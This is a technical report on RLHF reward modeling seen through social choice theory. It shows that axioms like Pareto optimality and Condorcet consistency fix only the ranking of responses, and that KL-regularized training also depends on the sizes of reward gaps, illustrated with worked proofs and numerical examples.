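# Why voting axioms leave the scale of a learned reward open

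## How conflicting comparisons become a reward and then a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. People compare responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each response a number, and further training then pushes the language model towards responses with high numbers. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training, the stages after a model's initial training on a large body of text, into instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning (where RLHF dominates) and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

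People often disagree about which response is better, but the reward model gives each response a single number. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, have therefore begun to treat that number as the outcome of a vote. They check it against axioms, the formal standards they apply to election rules. They have mostly used axioms about how the numbers rank the responses, but the later training uses the numbers themselves.

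### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole process for InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers. GPT-3 first learned to imitate demonstrations of good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. The result was a policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule of behaviour. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over responses *y* to each prompt *x*, written π(*y* | *x*). This early policy later serves as the reference policy, π_ref, and further training may not move too far from it.

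In the second stage, a labeler ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model was trained on these comparisons, drawn from some 33,000 prompts. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward *r*(*x*, *y*). Training adjusts the model so that the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher reward. The penalty for a poor fit depends only on the gap between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every reward leaves every gap unchanged, so the comparisons do not determine that constant. Ouyang and his co-authors set it by shifting the rewards until the labelers' own demonstrations had an average reward of zero.

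The last stage used the reward model and about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels. The policy produced a response to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores. Labelers took no part in this stage, so their judgments of responses could influence it only through the function *r*.

Labelers are asked for comparisons even though the last stage needs numbers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) explains in a footnote that people found it hard to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that comparisons worked almost as well on synthetic tasks. Comparisons therefore make sense for the labelers, but they record only which option is better, so the fitting step has to supply the quantities.

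### Disagreement turns fitting into voting

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Most comparisons had only one labeler, to limit costs, so much of the disagreement would not appear in the data as conflicting labels on the same pair.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines individual judgments from two datasets in which several people labeled every pair. Annotators diverged on about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences. For one prompt, which asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, people disagreed over whether a 356-word response or a 53-word one was preferable. Most of the divergence came from length, formatting, level of difficulty and unclear prompts, while outright errors in the responses were a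 smaller factor. This breakdown by cause is rough, because it rests on hand-coding of fairly small samples and the coders agreed only moderately. Still, it is hard to treat a preference for short answers as a failure to see that the long one is better.

When disagreement is only noise around a common truth, fitting a reward is ordinary statistical estimation, and more labels bring the estimate closer to the truth. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, accept this view for some problems but reject it where people hold different values or priorities. In those cases, the fitting step must still give each response one number, and those numbers determine whose preference prevails on each disputed pair. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, conclude that reward modeling then becomes a form of preference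 aggregation, whatever its designers intended.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) make the comparison with voting exact in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. They define a voting rule as a procedure that takes a set of pairwise comparisons from each voter and returns a reward function. The voters may be people or, in the application that interests them most, written principles such as helpfulness, each of which favours one response of a pair. The loss function, the formula that adds up the penalties for poor fit, determines the rule. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) build different loss functions to reproduce different classical voting rules, which suggests that the choice of loss is more than a technical detail.

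A small example shows what such a choice can decide. Take one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, which play the part of candidates. Five annotators rank them:

| Number of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A might be a long, thorough answer, B a short one, and C a short one with a clumsy ending. Three people want thoroughness and rank the answers A, B, C, while two want brevity and rank them B, C, A. Together, these five rankings are called the profile. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and everyone prefers B to C, so the pairwise majorities give the order A, B, C.

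The responses can also be ranked by total wins. Five annotators with three pairs each make fifteen comparisons, of which B wins seven, A six and C two. On the same data, following the majority in each pair puts A on top, while adding up wins puts B on top. Halpern and colleagues show that the usual fitting method, the Bradley–Terry model, also ranks responses by total wins when each response can take any score and every pair counts equally. So a developer who runs the standard fit on this profile ranks B first even though a 3 to 2 majority prefers A to B, probably without realizing that this is a choice.

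Reward learning differs from an election, which has a fixed list of candidates and usually ends with a winner. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that RLHF annotators see only a sample of unlimited possible responses, and the reward has to cover responses that none of them has seen. The reward also has to be a real number for each response. Social choice theorists commonly handle this by sorting the responses from highest reward to lowest and judging the ranking. This lets them use two centuries of work on elections, but it discards the distances between the numbers.

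### Order and size

A list of who came first, second and third in a race is ordinal information because it gives only the order. The finishing times are cardinal information because they also give the gaps between runners. The list doesn't show whether the winner finished ahead by a tenth of a second or by two minutes.

Convention still sets the zero point and unit of a cardinal scale. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The gaps are 10 and 20 degrees in Celsius and 18 and 36 in Fahrenheit, so the second gap is twice the first on both scales. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a positive affine transformation, which multiplies by a positive constant and then adds a constant. Applied to a reward *r*, such a transformation gives *ar* + *b*, where *a* > 0. It multiplies every gap between rewards by *a*, so the ratios between gaps stay the same.

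An increasing transformation is a much looser thing. It replaces *r* with *f*(*r*), where *f* is any strictly increasing function, so that a higher number always stays higher. Every ranking survives, and the ratios between gaps in general do not. Suppose some rule gives the three responses in the example the rewards 2, 1 and 0:

| Reward | A | B | C | Gap A–B | Gap B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
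| *r* | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2*r* + 3 (positive affine) | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *r*³ (increasing, not affine) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

All three rows rank A over B over C. B is halfway between A and C in the first two rows, but in the third it is far below A and close to C.

### What the training objective does with the reward

The final stage looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

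The first term is the average reward of the policy π's responses to prompts drawn from the training set *D*. The second is the KL penalty, named for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average of the logarithm of π(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*) over the prompts and the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and an unrestrained policy may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. Ziegler and colleagues found that letting the policy move further from the reference raised the reward but made the text less natural.

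A larger coefficient β pulls the policy more strongly toward the reference. (Some authors, including Halpern and colleagues, write the coefficient as 1/β, so a larger β has the opposite effect.) At β = 0.05, one of the values in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, each unit of divergence subtracts 0.05 from the reward. If all the rewards are multiplied by ten and β stays the same, the penalty for the same divergence becomes one-tenth as large relative to the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's own outputs to keep the scale consistent across training. But *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that reward models trained in different settings had very different output ranges and that its reinforcement learning runs were quite robust to this. A change of scale may therefore not always have a visible effect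 on the trained model.

Tuning β can undo a common factor in the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the objective as dividing β by ten. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the optimal policy, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. But no choice of β can undo the cubing in the last row of the table.

Suppose one policy always answers the example prompt with B, and another answers with A half the time and C half the time. Under rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, both policies earn 1 on average. Under rewards of 8, 1 and 0, the first policy still earns 1, but the mixed policy earns 4. Each policy's KL penalty stays the same because it doesn't depend on the reward. The objective for the mixed policy therefore rises by three points, even though nobody's ranking of A, B and C has changed, because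 a policy's average reward depends on the gaps between the rewards as well as their order.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model. The issue remains, because their derivation starts from the same objective and keeps β, with a reward that is implicit in the policy's probabilities.

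### The claim

Ge and colleagues state that their axioms concern only how the reward ranks the candidates. For instance, their axiom of Pareto optimality requires B to score above C in the example, because all five annotators prefer B, but a lead of either 0.001 or 1,000 would satisfy it. This report examines the claim that axioms carried over from elections generally have this limitation. They constrain the ranking, while KL-regularized training acts on the gaps between scores, so two rewards can satisfy the same axioms and train different models. Halpern and colleagues give a related warning that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not produce a policy that has them. Dai and Fleisig partly address the problem by rewriting unanimity and Condorcet consistency with a margin ε that a gap must exceed.

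Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, whose annotators score each response from 1 to 5, and measured the average reward gap between the two responses in held-out pairs. The gap was 1.57 where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, 1.34 where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 where most annotators had called the pair a tie. A policy trained on that reward would have nearly as much to gain from taking a side in a real dispute as from following a consensus, and checking only the ranking would not reveal this.

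A Bradley–Terry fit makes the gaps less arbitrary by tying them to how often annotators chose one response over another. But how often annotators prefer a response is different from how strongly they prefer it. All five annotators in the example might prefer B to C only slightly, while the two who put A last might find it close to useless, and the table of rankings would not show the difference.

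## What Pareto, anonymity and Condorcet consistency require of a reward

We state the axioms for a reward on one prompt *x* with a finite set of responses. Each of *n* annotators ranks all the responses without ties. Their rankings form the profile σ, and a rule *F* turns the profile into a reward, *r* = *F*(σ). The number of annotators who prefer response *y* to response *z* is *n*(*y* ≻ *z*). In the five-annotator example, *n*(B ≻ C) is 5.

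### The axioms as inequalities

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, write four axioms as conditions on the reward. A rule satisfies an axiom if its reward meets the condition on every profile. Here *y* and *z* are responses to the same prompt:

| Axiom | When the profile looks like this | The reward must satisfy | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
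| Pareto optimality | every annotator prefers *y* to *z* | *r*(*y*) > *r*(*z*) | *r*(B) > *r*(C) |
| Majority consistency | more than half of the annotators rank *y* first | *r*(*y*) > *r*(*z*) for every other *z* | *r*(A) > *r*(B) and *r*(A) > *r*(C) |
| Condorcet consistency | *y* beats every other response by a majority | *r*(*y*) > *r*(*z*) for every other *z* | *r*(A) > *r*(B) and *r*(A) > *r*(C) |
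| Pairwise majority consistency | the majority preferences form a ranking | *r*(*y*) > *r*(*z*) whenever a majority prefers *y* to *z* | *r*(A) > *r*(B) > *r*(C) |

Pareto optimality is the weakest of these axioms on the example profile. B and C are the only pair that everyone ranks the same way, so A can go anywhere, and three of the six possible orders pass. The unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit, which ranks the responses B, A, C, passes Pareto optimality but fails the other three axioms. Condorcet consistency requires A to rank first but allows B and C in either order, while pairwise majority consistency determines the whole order.

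Majority preferences can also form a cycle. In an example from Nasipuri and colleagues, one annotator ranks four responses G, D, E, F, a second ranks them G, E, F, D, and a third ranks them F, D, E, G. D beats E, E beats F and F beats D, each by 2 to 1. No ranking agrees with all the majorities, so pairwise majority consistency requires nothing in this case. But G beats each of the others by 2 to 1, so Condorcet consistency still requires G on top. A rule can therefore satisfy pairwise majority consistency and fail Condorcet consistency, even though Nasipuri and colleagues introduce Condorcet consistency as the weaker axiom.

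The inequalities have to be strict. If the axioms allowed ties, a reward of zero for every response would pass them all.

### Any increasing transformation passes too

Suppose a reward *r* passes one of the axioms in the table. For each prompt *x*, choose any strictly increasing function *f*ₓ, and define a new reward

$$r'(x,y) = f_x\big(r(x,y)\big).$$

Then *r*′ passes the same axiom. The proof takes three steps:

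1. The condition that triggers each axiom refers only to the annotators' rankings. The profile therefore fixes a list of ordered pairs (*y*, *z*), and *r* passes exactly when *r*(*x*, *y*) > *r*(*x*, *z*) for every pair on the list.
2. Replacing *r* with *r*′ changes nobody's ranking, so the list stays the same.
3. For every pair on the list, *r*(*x*, *y*) > *r*(*x*, *z*). Since *f*ₓ is strictly increasing, *f*ₓ(*r*(*x*, *y*)) > *f*ₓ(*r*(*x*, *z*)), which is the inequality that *r*′ needs.

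Conversely, if two rewards rank the responses to every prompt in the same way, with the same ties, then some increasing function turns one into the other. One such function maps each value of the first reward to the matching value of the second, with straight lines between those points. Two rewards that give the same rankings therefore pass or fail each axiom together. In the example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C pass all four axioms. So do rewards of 8, 1 and 0, and rewards of 1,000, 999.999 and 0.

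The function may differ from prompt to prompt because the inequalities only compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose the five annotators rank the responses to a second prompt in the same pattern. A rule could give rewards of 2, 1 and 0 on the first prompt and 200, 100 and 0 on the second without breaking any axiom.

Dai and Fleisig define an alternative as a prompt together with its response and assume that comparisons across prompts make sense. If annotators did compare an answer about necklaces with an answer about tax law, the axioms would impose inequalities between rewards for different prompts, and using a separate function for each prompt could violate them. This setup makes it harder to see that the axioms impose no such inequalities on ordinary preference data, which contain no comparisons across prompts. When Nasipuri and colleagues pooled the rankings for hundreds of questions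 into one problem, no constraint linked a response to one question with a response to another.

The proof covers only axioms that amount to a list of inequalities of this kind. Axioms that constrain the reward values themselves must be analyzed separately. One example is a limit on how much the rewards may change when someone adds near-copies of a response.

### Anonymity limits the rule

Anonymity has a different form. It requires that for every reordering τ of the annotators,

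$$F(\sigma_{\tau(1)},\dots,\sigma_{\tau(n)}) = F(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n).$$

Anonymity is a condition on how *F* behaves across profiles, so a single reward cannot satisfy or violate it. Suppose a developer copies the ranking of annotator 1, giving 2 to her first choice, 1 to her second and 0 to her third. She is one of the three who want thoroughness, so A, B and C get 2, 1 and 0. That reward satisfies every axiom in the table. The violation of anonymity appears only if she swaps ballots with one of the two people who want brevity. Three annotators still rank the responses A, B, C and two still rank them B, C, A, but now B gets 2, C gets 1 and A gets 0.

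A transformed reward still satisfies anonymity if the transformation doesn't depend on who cast which ballot. If *F* returns the same reward before and after two annotators swap ballots, applying *f*ₓ to that reward also gives the same result. The transformation may depend on the vote counts. For example, a developer could multiply the gaps by ten whenever all the annotators agree on a first choice, because swapping ballots doesn't change whether they agree. Multiplying the gaps only when annotator 1 likes the winner would violate anonymity, because a swap could change whether annotator 1 does. Anonymity therefore prevents annotators' identities from affecting the size of the gaps but doesn't otherwise restrict it.

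### The region of passing rewards

Up to an added constant, two gaps describe a reward in the example: *g* = *r*(A) − *r*(B) and *h* = *r*(B) − *r*(C). Each possible reward is then a point on a plane, and each axiom picks out a region:

- Pareto optimality requires *h* > 0, which is half of the plane.
- Condorcet consistency requires *g* > 0 and *g* + *h* > 0, which is a wedge. It contains the point (1, −0.5), where C scores above B although all five annotators prefer B.
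- Pairwise majority consistency requires *g* > 0 and *h* > 0, which is a quadrant.

The quadrant contains (1, 1), (7, 1) and (0.001, 1,000). When *m* responses have a majority ranking, pairwise majority consistency requires only that the *m* − 1 reward gaps between consecutively ranked responses be positive. For 30 prompts with four responses each, 90 gaps can therefore take any positive value.

Each of these regions is a cone, because multiplying a passing reward by any positive number gives another passing reward. The strict inequalities also exclude the edges of the region. No passing reward has the smallest gaps, since halving all the gaps always gives another passing reward. To compute a single reward from the axioms, a developer has to add something else, such as a loss function or a minimum gap.

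### When the reward must be linear

So far each response could have any reward. A working reward model instead computes the reward from features of the text, so that it can score new responses. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case. A vector **x**_*y* of *d* numbers describes response *y*, and the reward is its inner product with a parameter vector θ:

$$r_\theta(y) = \langle \theta, \mathbf{x}_y \rangle = \theta_1 x_{y,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{y,d}.$$

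This matches a neural reward model in which the internal representation of the text is fixed and only the last layer is still being trained.

A linear reward can't produce every ranking. If three responses have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, the reward either rises or falls with that feature. Only two of the six rankings are possible, and the middle response can never come first.

There may be no linear reward that produces the majority's ranking, even when each annotator's own ranking fits some linear reward. Ge and her co-authors give an example with three features. One response sits at (¼, ¼, ¼), and six others have 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest. Each of three annotators ranks the first response second, behind a different favourite, so it beats every rival by majority and is the Condorcet winner. But its reward is (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/4, which is at most three-quarters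 of the largest |θᵢ|. One of the other six always has a reward equal to that largest value, so the Condorcet winner can never have the highest reward. Their version of pairwise majority consistency therefore applies only when some linear reward can produce the majority ranking.

Their main negative result concerns the way developers usually fit rewards. A loss-based rule chooses θ to minimize

$$\sum_{y \neq z} n(y \succ z)\; \ell\big(r_\theta(z) - r_\theta(y)\big),$$

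where ℓ is a penalty on the gap in the wrong direction. Bradley–Terry fitting uses ℓ(*t*) = ln(1 + *eᵗ*). The theorem requires that ℓ falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either convex and nondecreasing or strictly convex. For any such loss, there is a profile on which the rule violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency.

The proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each. Let δ be a very small positive number:

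| Response | Features | Near-copy | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | (2, 1) | U′ | (2 − δ, 1) |
| V | (1, 1) | V′ | (1 − δ, 1) |
| W | (0, 0) | W′ | (−δ, 2δ) |

Sixty percent of annotators rank the responses U, U′, V, V′, W′, W, and the rest rank them W′, W, V′, V, U′, U. Everyone prefers W′ to W, but each response is almost identical to its copy, so the fit depends almost entirely on comparisons between the U, V and W groups. As δ shrinks, the Bradley–Terry solution approaches θ ≈ (0.27, 0). W gets a reward of 0 and W′ gets about −0.27δ, so the fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference. It also breaks pairwise majority consistency, because a linear reward could have produced the ranking that 60% of annotators gave.

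The loss function allows this because it depends on the size of a gap. Putting W′ above W would require θ₂ to exceed half of θ₁, which would worsen the fit on the large gaps between groups. Leaving W′ slightly below W adds almost nothing to the loss, but it fully violates the axiom, which doesn't depend on the size of the reversal.

The published proof contains an incorrect parameter value, which Nasipuri and colleagues say can be corrected. The version above follows Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026), which sets the second feature of W′ at 2δ so that the annotators in the example actually agree about W′ and W. Rawat also simulated the fit with between 5 and 2,000 noisy comparisons per pair, over 30 random seeds. As the number of comparisons grew, the share of Bradley–Terry fits that violated each axiom rose to one, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the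 failure. He used a profile designed to break the rule, so the simulation doesn't establish how often real preference data would break it.

Restricting the reward causes the Pareto failure. The unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks by total wins and so satisfies Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy prove similar failures for polynomial rewards of bounded degree, so allowing somewhat richer rewards is not enough to restore Pareto optimality.

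### A rule that repairs the ranking

Ge and colleagues propose an alternative based on the Copeland score, the number of other responses that a response beats by majority. In the five-annotator example, A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0. Their rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the remaining responses that some linear reward could place there while preserving the positions already filled and every unanimous preference, and it picks the one with the highest Copeland score.

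The explicit Pareto step is necessary because, as Ge and her co-authors prove, any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority violates Pareto optimality on some profile. Their proof again uses a Condorcet winner that no linear reward can put first, so any such rule ranks another response above it. For each response the rule might put first, they find a set of ballots with the same majorities in which every annotator prefers the Condorcet winner to that response.

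With the Pareto step included, the rule satisfies Pareto optimality, majority consistency and the paper's version of pairwise majority consistency. It also satisfies winner monotonicity, which means the top response stays on top if an annotator moves it up. These guarantees hold when a linear reward could produce each annotator's ranking.

The rule produces a ranking, but training requires a reward, so Ge and her co-authors look for a θ with *r*_θ(*y*) ≥ *r*_θ(*z*) + 1 whenever *y* ranks above *z*. The 1 is only a computational convenience. A margin of 0.01 or 500 would have worked as well, because if θ produces the ranking with no ties, a large enough multiple of θ satisfies all the inequalities. Multiplying θ by any positive number *t* multiplies every reward by *t* and leaves the ranking unchanged. The repaired rule therefore has the same freedom of scale as the rule it replaces, and it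 has no loss function to fix the scale.

### A method that every passing reward solves

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that linear rewards can match the annotators. They add a separate correction *s*_*y* to the reward of each response:

$$r(y) = \langle \theta, \mathbf{x}_y \rangle + s_y.$$

They then look for the θ and corrections that minimize the total size of the corrections, Σ|*s*_*y*|. Whenever everyone or a majority prefers *y* to *z*, the gap *r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*) must be at least a margin η, and each component of θ must lie between −1 and 1. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

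Circular majorities would make the constraints contradictory, so the method orders the responses from fewest to most majority defeats and drops the majorities that conflict with this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, because if everyone prefers *y* to *z*, then *y* beats *z* and everything that *z* beats, so *y* has fewer defeats. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so it comes first and keeps all its wins. An earlier version of the program dropped every majority constraint whenever a cycle appeared, and it failed Condorcet consistency on the four-response example with G.

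With this procedure, every feasible solution passes all four axioms in the table, whether or not it minimizes the corrections, so the axioms don't determine which feasible solution is chosen. That depends on the preference for small corrections, the margin η and the limits on θ. A second version of the program adds a weight λ, which sets how heavily to penalize the linear part of the reward for missing the margin on its own.

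These choices may still leave the scale open. Suppose one feature describes the five-annotator example, with values of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, so that the linear rewards are 2θ, θ and 0. The paper's experiments use a margin of η = 0.00001, so every θ from 0.00001 to 1 satisfies the constraints without corrections. All these values are equally optimal in both versions of the program, and the details of the software determine which one is chosen. The gaps between rewards are 100,000 times larger at θ = 1 than at θ = 0.00001.

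Where corrections are necessary, the margin and the limits on θ set the overall size. The paper says that the limits on θ fix "the scale", but the number 1 is still a convention, because multiplying both the limit and the margin by ten multiplies every solution by ten and leaves each ranking unchanged.

Nasipuri and her co-authors tested the method on rankings from a study of group deliberation, in which people in groups of five each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions at a time and described each question and statement with 768 features. Only the linear part of the reward can score new text, so they evaluated that part without the corrections. The version with λ reversed 1.4% of the unanimous and majority preferences, compared with 17.5% for a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

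This is a large improvement in the rankings, but they counted reversals on the same preferences they had used for fitting, so the figures don't show how either reward would rank new statements. Also, when they compressed the features to between 150 and 500 dimensions, the Bradley–Terry reward reversed fewer *unanimous* preferences than the new method, for example 3.3% against 5.1% at 500 dimensions.

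On the same data, tiny gaps between rewards are enough to satisfy the axioms. If θ is zero and the corrections for each question's four statements are spaced 0.00001 apart in the required order, every axiom holds, and the corrections for all 500 questions add up to 0.02. The program returned a different solution only because its corrections are smaller, with a total of about 0.002.

### Whether a restricted class settles the scale

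Not every increasing transformation of a linear reward is itself linear. If A, B and C have feature values of 2, 1 and 0, a linear reward always has the same gap between A and B as between B and C, so it cannot produce the rewards 8, 1 and 0 that result from cubing. This might suggest that a sufficiently restricted class of rewards determines the reward and makes the invariance proof irrelevant in practice.

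The restriction limits the ratios between the gaps, but in this example the ratio comes entirely from the feature values. If A's feature value were 8 instead of 2, the first gap would be seven times the second, with the same ballots. θ can still be any positive number, so the overall size of the gaps remains open.

Adding features loosens the restriction. If A is at (2, 0), B at (1, 1) and C at (0, 0), the two gaps are θ₁ − θ₂ and θ₁ + θ₂. These can take any pair of values, so the quadrant of passing rewards is fully available again. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that a linear reward can produce every ranking of up to *d* + 1 responses, unless the responses' features line up in a special way. Similar algebra shows it can also produce every set of gaps. With 768 features and four statements per question, linearity puts almost no limit on the gaps within a single question.

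Linearity restricts the reward more across prompts than within a single prompt, because the same θ applies to all of them. A developer can't apply a different increasing function to the rewards on each prompt and expect the result to stay linear. This limits how large the reward gaps on one prompt can be relative to those on another. But doubling θ doubles every gap on every prompt, so a factor common to all prompts is still undetermined.

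The same holds for a neural reward model that ends in an ordinary linear layer, because doubling that layer's weights and bias doubles every reward. If a model limits its output to a fixed interval, such as 0 to 1, the gaps between rewards can't exceed the interval's length, but the developer can still make them as small as they like.

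## How KL-regularized training turns reward gaps into probabilities

The axioms require some gaps between rewards to be positive but don't specify their sizes. Training turns each gap into a change in how often the model gives one response rather than another. If training has fully optimized the model, an exact formula links this change to the gap.

### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt with finitely many responses, and drop *x* from the notation. On this prompt, the training objective is

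$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The full objective averages *J* over prompts. If the policy can take any distribution on each prompt, the problem splits into a separate one for each prompt, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows. The unique maximizer of *J* is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

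The proof starts from the answer. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z.$$

Putting this expression into *J* makes the reference policy cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best policy, and its score is β ln *Z*.

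Rafailov and colleagues prove the formula this way, while Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses a Lagrange multiplier. The formula is much older than language models. According to Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

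Training therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by *e*^(*r*/β), and dividing by *Z* makes the results sum to one. A response that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. Zhao also distinguishes this ideal optimum from the algorithms that approximate it, and a real training run may stop well short of the optimum.

Comparing two responses *y* and *z* removes *Z*:

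$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(z)} - \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)} = \frac{r(y) - r(z)}{\beta}.$$

The left side is the change in the log-odds of *y* against *z*, which equals the gap divided by β. Knowing the ranking is enough to tell the direction of this change, but not its size. At β = 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. At β = 0.05, one of the values in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the same gap multiplies them by *e*²⁰, or about 485 million.

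### Three rewards with the same ranking

Return to the five annotators, three of whom rank the responses A, B, C and two B, C, A. Suppose that the reference policy gives the thorough answer A 5% of the time, the short answer B 15% and the clumsy answer C 80%. Set β = 1 and train on three different rewards. The column of weights shows the reference probability times *eʳ* for each response:

| Rewards for A, B, C | Weights | *Z* | A | B | C | Likeliest |
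|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.800 | C |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.369, 0.408, 0.800 | 1.577 | 0.234 | 0.259 | 0.507 | C |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 0.369, 1.003, 0.800 | 2.172 | 0.170 | 0.462 | 0.368 | B |
| 5, 1, 0 | 7.421, 0.408, 0.800 | 8.628 | 0.860 | 0.047 | 0.093 | A |

All three rewards rank A over B over C, so they satisfy Pareto optimality, majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency. But the trained model's most likely answer is different for each one. The cubed rewards of 8, 1 and 0 from earlier would raise the probability of A to 99%.

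A response's probability after training depends on the other responses' rewards as well as its own. B has a reward of 1 in both 2, 1, 0 and 5, 1, 0, yet training raises its probability from 15% to 26% in the first case and cuts it to 5% in the second. Under the formula for π\*, a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β ln *Z*, which is 0.46 in the first case and 2.16 in the second. Raising A's reward raises this threshold for every other response.

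All five annotators prefer B to C, and each reward raises the odds of B against C. But with rewards of 5, 1 and 0, the trained model still produces C about twice as often as B, because C was more than five times as likely as B before training.

The log-odds identity also shows exactly where the favourite changes. In terms of the gaps *g* (A over B) and *h* (B over C), at β = 1:

- A becomes likelier than B when *g* exceeds ln 3, about 1.10.
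- B becomes likelier than C when *h* exceeds ln(16/3), about 1.67.
- A becomes likelier than C when *g* + *h* exceeds ln 16, about 2.77.

These three lines divide the quadrant that pairwise majority consistency allows into one region for each possible favourite. The positions of the lines depend on the reference probabilities and β, not on the ballots.

A developer who dislikes the result can try another β, but this gives only limited control. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, C is the most likely response when β is above 0.72, and A is when β is below it. At the crossover, A and C each have 36% and B has 27%, which is the most B can reach at any β. With rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, B is the most likely response for every β from about 0.1 to 1.1, and its share peaks at 68%. Over most of that range, no choice of β for the first set of rewards reproduces the probabilities that the second set gives.

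### The policies that a passing reward can produce

The example picks three rewards by hand, but the same formula describes every policy that an axiom permits. Assume that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, and consider any policy π that does the same. Its density ratios are

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

For each of the four axioms that are inequalities between rewards, π is the optimal policy for some reward that satisfies the axiom if and only if the density ratios *w*, treated as a reward, also satisfy it.

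To prove one direction, suppose π is optimal for a reward *r* that passes the axiom. Then *w*(*y*) = *e*^(*r*(*y*)/β)/*Z*, which increases with *r*(*y*). The ratios therefore rank the responses in the same order as *r*, so they pass the axiom too.

For the other direction, suppose that the ratios pass the axiom and set

$$r(y) = \beta \ln w(y).$$

The logarithm is increasing, so *r* also passes. With this reward, π_ref(*y*) *e*^(*r*(*y*)/β) equals π(*y*). These values already add up to one, so the optimal policy is π.

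If a developer has a reward with the required ranking, an increasing transformation can turn it into this *r*, which is β times the log density ratio. Rafailov and colleagues use the same expression to prove that DPO can represent any reward up to a constant for each prompt. Here it shows which policies are still possible once the ranking is fixed.

Suppose a developer wants the model to give A 40% of the time, B 50% and C 10%. The density ratios are 8, 3.33 and 0.125, which are in the same order as the majority ranking. At β = 1, rewards of 2.08, 1.20 and −2.08 produce this policy. No reward that ranks A first can produce a target of 20%, 70% and 10%, because B's ratio (4.67) would be higher than A's (4).

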